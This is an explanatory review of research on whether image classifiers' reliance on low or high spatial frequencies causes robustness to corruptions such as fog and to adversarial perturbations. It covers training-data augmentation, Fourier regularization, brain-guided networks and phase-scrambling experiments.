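Training on noise with fog's spectrum can make a network less accurate in fog, which suggests that a corruption's spectrum does not determine which training helps against it. Yin and colleagues measured how much fog typically changes each frequency component, generated random noise that matched fog's strength at each frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with this noise. Accuracy fell at all five fog strengths, from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the densest. The training did make the network more robust to single low-frequency waves.

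Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much, but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) point to a different problem, which is that fog has a specific spatial structure that its spectrum does not describe.

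The spectrum of an image corruption doesn't show whether each component changes predictably or at random. Halving a picture's contrast halves every component except the average brightness, so the change has the same spectrum shape as the picture. A component of strength 10 always changes by −5, whereas noise of the same strength might add 5 in one picture and subtract 5 in the next. A network trained on that noise learns that differences of this size are of little use for predicting the label. In a low-contrast picture, the remaining differences are small, but all of them are informative. Fog also lowers the contrast of whatever is behind it, so in both cases the network may ignore the differences it needs.

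This could also partly explain why Gaussian noise training did so badly on low-contrast pictures. It can't be the whole explanation, because the network behind the low-pass filter never trained on noise and still lost 13 points.

### Varied training pictures

AutoAugment did best in the comparison. It applies a mixture of image transformations that an automatic search selected for ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes them. The network trained with AutoAugment improved on every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73% to 71%. Despite its better average, it was still worse than the normal network at some individual frequencies.

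Later work has used much more varied training images. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained on computer-generated pictures as well as real ones, and transferred the style of other images onto them. They reached 93.5% accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 86% for AutoAugment in 2019. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) compares several kinds of artificial corruption, including low-frequency patterns and a mixture of low- and high-frequency noise, as ways to make a ResNet-18 more robust. The best compromise between simplicity and effect was a combination of contrast changes and noise, which covers both sides of the trade-off in the table, but it raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures only from 32.9% to 34.9%.

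Pushing a network towards low frequencies on its own has done little to improve accuracy across the full set of corruptions. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports that a training method favouring low-frequency activations raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 0.3 points. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 points and on images with added fog by about 2 points.

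Training on blurred pictures does not necessarily make a network rely on low frequencies either. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, networks trained on both blurred and sharp pictures could recognise objects from a wider range of frequency bands than other networks. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that begins with low-frequency pictures. The resulting networks were more robust to low-frequency corruptions, and the paper's interpretation is that they relied more on high frequencies. Training with blur may therefore help partly because it gives the network more bands to use when others are corrupted.

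### Changing the gradient directly

Data augmentation changes a network's frequency preferences only indirectly. Krishnamachari and colleagues instead added their sensitivity measure to the training loss, a method they call Fourier regularization:

loss = classification loss + λ · penalty

To favour low frequencies, the penalty is the share of the gradient's power above N/6 cycles in a picture N pixels wide, which is about 5 cycles on CIFAR-10 and 37 in a 224-pixel picture. Other versions favour the middle or high band. An all-frequency version uses

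penalty = Σₖ P(k) · log P(k)

where P(k) is the share of the power in the ring at k cycles. This sum is lowest when every ring has the same share. Training takes longer, because the penalty itself depends on a gradient and needs another backward pass.

The method clearly changes what a network can use. After a low-pass filter at 5 cycles, which cut a normal ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 18.6%, the low-frequency version still classified 78.3% of the pictures correctly. The price was a drop from 94.9% to 87.1% on unfiltered pictures. On larger pictures, from 25 ImageNet classes, there was almost no such cost. These are results for the larger pictures, with fairly mild corruptions:

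| Training | Unaltered | Defocus blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Low frequencies, λ = 0.5 | 84.4% | 63.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Low frequencies, λ = 1 | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| High frequencies, λ = 0.5 | 87.3% | 60.4% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| High frequencies, λ = 1 | 86.9% | 56.3% | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| All frequencies, λ = 0.5 | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
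| All frequencies, λ = 1 | 85.5% | 62.3% | 40.5% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

Favouring low frequencies helped against blur, and a stronger penalty helped more. The all-frequency version at λ = 0.5 did best against fog and reduced contrast. Krishnamachari and colleagues conclude that handling these corruptions requires sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies.

The other rows weaken that conclusion. Doubling λ from 0.5 lowered the all-frequency network's accuracy in fog from 59.7% to 40.5%, below the normal network's, and the high-frequency network also lost its advantage. Krishnamachari and colleagues chose 0.5 because it was the smallest value that gave the intended frequency profile, so a larger λ should not have made the profile less even. Something other than the profile must have contributed to the good results at 0.5.

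The penalty also does not limit the gradient's size, because it uses only each band's share of the power. An attacker can therefore switch bands. PGD perturbations against the regularized networks followed the new frequency profile, and those against a network steered to the middle band lay mostly in that band.

### Do robust networks prefer low frequencies?

Networks that resist attacks tend to favour low frequencies. Li and colleagues began with two networks that other studies had trained partly on animal brain data. One was a ResNet-18 for greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, trained to treat two pictures as similar if they caused similar activity in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1). The other was a VGG19 for greyscale Tiny ImageNet pictures, trained to predict both the labels and the responses of neurons in a monkey's V1. For each network, they measured the smallest perturbation that forced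 a chosen wrong label. It averaged 3.1/255 for the mouse network, compared with 1.3/255 without brain data. For the monkey network, it averaged 2.6/255, compared with 1.9/255 without brain data.

To measure frequency preference, they used hybrid pictures like those of Lin and colleagues, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, and varied the cutoff between the two. At some cutoff, the network is equally likely to name either picture. The lower this cutoff is, the fewer low frequencies the network needs to name the picture that supplied them. Training on mouse data lowered it from 8.4 to 5.9 cycles per image, out of a maximum of 16.

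They then tested 11 CIFAR-10 networks built or trained for robustness, most of them from RobustBench. All of these had a lower meeting point than normal networks, and all did better on common corruptions. Their adversarial perturbations also contained more low frequencies, in keeping with the spectra in earlier studies. (On ImageNet the contrast is less sharp. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds less high-frequency reliance in a normal vision transformer there than in its CIFAR-10 counterpart.)

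One of the 11 was an ordinary ResNet-18 behind a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves a wave's amplitude at 4 cycles per image. It did about as well as the more elaborate methods, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to roughly 90%. Li and colleagues imposed the low-frequency preference themselves, so the result is evidence that this preference causes robustness. Unlike rounding, the blur also did not block the attacker from computing gradients.

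A preference for low frequencies did not always go with greater robustness. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose with a moderate blur but fell again with a stronger one. Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks favoured low frequencies but still did worse on corruptions than a normal network, which Li and colleagues attribute to their low accuracy on unaltered pictures. The monkey network withstood perturbations 37% larger than its counterpart without brain data did, but the spectrum of those perturbations hardly moved towards low frequencies. Li and colleagues suspect that the monkey's V1 encodes other robust features. They estimate that a typical neuron there prefers about 16 cycles per image, compared with under 3 for the mouse.

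A correlation between robustness and frequency preference could also arise because training for robustness produces the preference as a side effect. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* finds that units in robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those of monkey V1 neurons than units in non-robust networks do.

### The correlation across 48 networks

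Most of these comparisons mix different network designs or cover only a few training methods. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided both problems by comparing 48 ResNet-50s, which share one design but were trained with many different methods. They defined low-frequency bias as the share of its accuracy that a network keeps on low-pass filtered pictures, averaged over four cut-offs from 10% to 40% of the spectrum. High-frequency bias is the same measure for high-pass filtered pictures. They compared both biases with accuracy on ordinary test pictures, on corrupted or unusually hard photographs, on sketches and other renderings, and under a PGD attack.

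Across all 48 networks, a stronger low-frequency bias correlated with more adversarial robustness, but it had no meaningful correlation with the other kinds of accuracy. This is partly because networks with and without adversarial training showed different trends, which offset each other somewhat when pooled. Among networks without adversarial training, a stronger bias correlated moderately with better results on everything except ordinary test pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, it correlated with lower accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted pictures, while adversarial robustness rose and then fell as the bias increased.

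High-frequency bias correlated positively with every kind of accuracy except adversarial robustness. Networks that could use some high-frequency information did better than those that could use none, but beyond a certain point, being able to use more did not help. Even the most capable network recognised only 9% of high-pass filtered pictures on average.

The correlation with adversarial robustness comes largely from the adversarially trained networks, which were all trained with one recipe under different attack settings. The correlation doesn't show whether low-frequency bias would help by itself. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested, including shape bias, is enough to explain generalization, though a bias might still help when combined with something else.

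Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation function of CLIP's ResNet-50, which made the network favour low frequencies more strongly. Its accuracy on a newer set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10's rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, but its accuracy under PGD attacks with a budget of about 8/255 fell from 41% to 27%. Accuracy under shot noise, a high-frequency corruption, also fell, from 39% to 26%, although it should have risen according to the low-frequency argument.

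The PGD result calls for some caution, because networks without adversarial training usually keep almost no accuracy at this budget. The 41% therefore suggests that the attack was too weak to find the best perturbations, and a smoother activation function may simply have given the attack more useful gradients. But accuracy also fell from 16% to 4% under an attack that uses the network's scores instead of gradients, so better gradients are probably not the whole explanation.

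### Steering networks to the bands that brain-guided networks favour

The most thorough attempt to separate cause from correlation is the May 2026 study by Shao and colleagues. They started from neural guidance, a method that trains a network to classify pictures while making its last internal layer resemble activity in one region of the human brain, recorded by fMRI as people looked at photographs. Earlier work by the same group had used seven regions in turn, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), a late stage of object recognition. Networks guided by later regions were more robust. Guidance by random signals, or by responses to the wrong pictures, did not have this effect.

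Shao and colleagues attacked these networks and their controls with PGD at 4/255 and measured how much of each successful perturbation's power lay in each octave. (The two lowest octaves formed one band.) They then compared the shift in each band with the gain in robustness, across ten networks:

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
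| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Power in the 28–56 cycle band, which people needed in the masking experiment of Subramanian and colleagues, has a correlation of 0.98 with robustness. That doesn't by itself show that this band makes networks robust. Each band's power is measured as a share of the total, so a network with less power in the top octave must have more elsewhere, and the four correlations are not independent. The negative correlation at 7–14 cycles also doesn't fit a simple preference for low frequencies.

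The next step was to impose the same preferences without any brain data. Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories and replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with partly scrambled versions. Each frequency component kept its amplitude A and got a new phase:

new phase = angle of [M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ)]

Here φ is the original phase, φᵣ is a random one, and M is a mask between 0 and 1. A component is unchanged where M is 1, but where M is 0 its stripes move to a random position, so the edges and shapes that depended on it disappear. A filter would only remove the unwanted bands from some of the pictures, and the network could keep using them in the rest. Scrambling leaves the bands at full strength but makes them misleading. When Shao and colleagues tried filters, the frequency shifts were less precise and robustness did not improve.

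They tested masks that preserved the human band, only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles, or a wider low range with soft edges. For each setting they trained five networks and measured accuracy under PGD at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The printed formula for the human-band mask would centre it near 23 cycles per image, not 40, but the trained networks did shift towards the intended band, so the formula probably counts octaves from a starting frequency that the paper leaves out.

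Steering networks towards the human band made them clearly less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering them towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly. Shao and colleagues also steered networks towards both bands at once, because the brain-guided networks had shifted towards both. These networks came closest to the frequency profile of the brain-guided networks, but their robustness was again below normal.

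In the reverse experiment, they scrambled one band and left the rest intact. Scrambling the human band lowered robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles lowered it more. The human band therefore contains something useful for robustness, but it is not uniquely important.

Low frequencies might still explain the benefit of brain guidance if a larger shift brought a larger gain. To check this, Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks, starting from already trained weights as they had with the brain-guided ones. One shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the brain-guided networks and was no more robust than any of them. The other, trained with a mixture of soft masks, shifted up to four times as far and was as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area (LO). Shao and colleagues call such gains modest. But LO is a late region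 and comes just before TO in their list, so the second network may have recovered a considerable part of the benefit, though it shifted much further than the brain-guided networks did.

### Why frequency preference looks like a by-product

A common cause would explain these results. Brain guidance might teach a network features that stay stable when an object moves, turns or is lit differently, such as the object's overall form. Those features contain more of some frequencies than others, so learning them would change the network's frequency profile as well as make it more robust. The profile and robustness would then be strongly correlated, even if the profile contributed little to robustness. A network that learns only to rely on the same frequencies could still use fragile patterns within them.

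Shao and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing how networks and the brain group pictures. For 1,000 photographs, they calculated how different every pair was in a network's last internal layer, did the same for one person's brain activity in V1, V4 and TO, and correlated the two sets of differences. Most of the frequency-steered networks were no closer to the brain than normally trained ones. Mixed low-frequency masks increased the similarity slightly in V1 and V4, but far less than brain guidance did. Copying the frequencies therefore did little to make the networks organise pictures as the brain does.

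This does not show that the brain-like organisation causes the robustness. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found that they poorly matched the monkey's higher visual areas, V4 and IT. A network can therefore become robust without becoming more brain-like. Similarly, adversarial training widened the measured frequency channel, making it less like the human one.

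Low-frequency preference may still matter when the network's structure enforces it. Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures, so a network could still use fine detail wherever that lowered its loss. Li and colleagues used a blur layer that prevented this, and it produced larger gains in robustness. Shao and colleagues caution that such a layer also changes the gradients used for training and attack, which makes the cause of those gains hard to isolate. Scrambled pictures may also do harm themselves, because they look unlike any photograph. If they lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, they also lower accuracy under attack, whichever frequency band they preserve.
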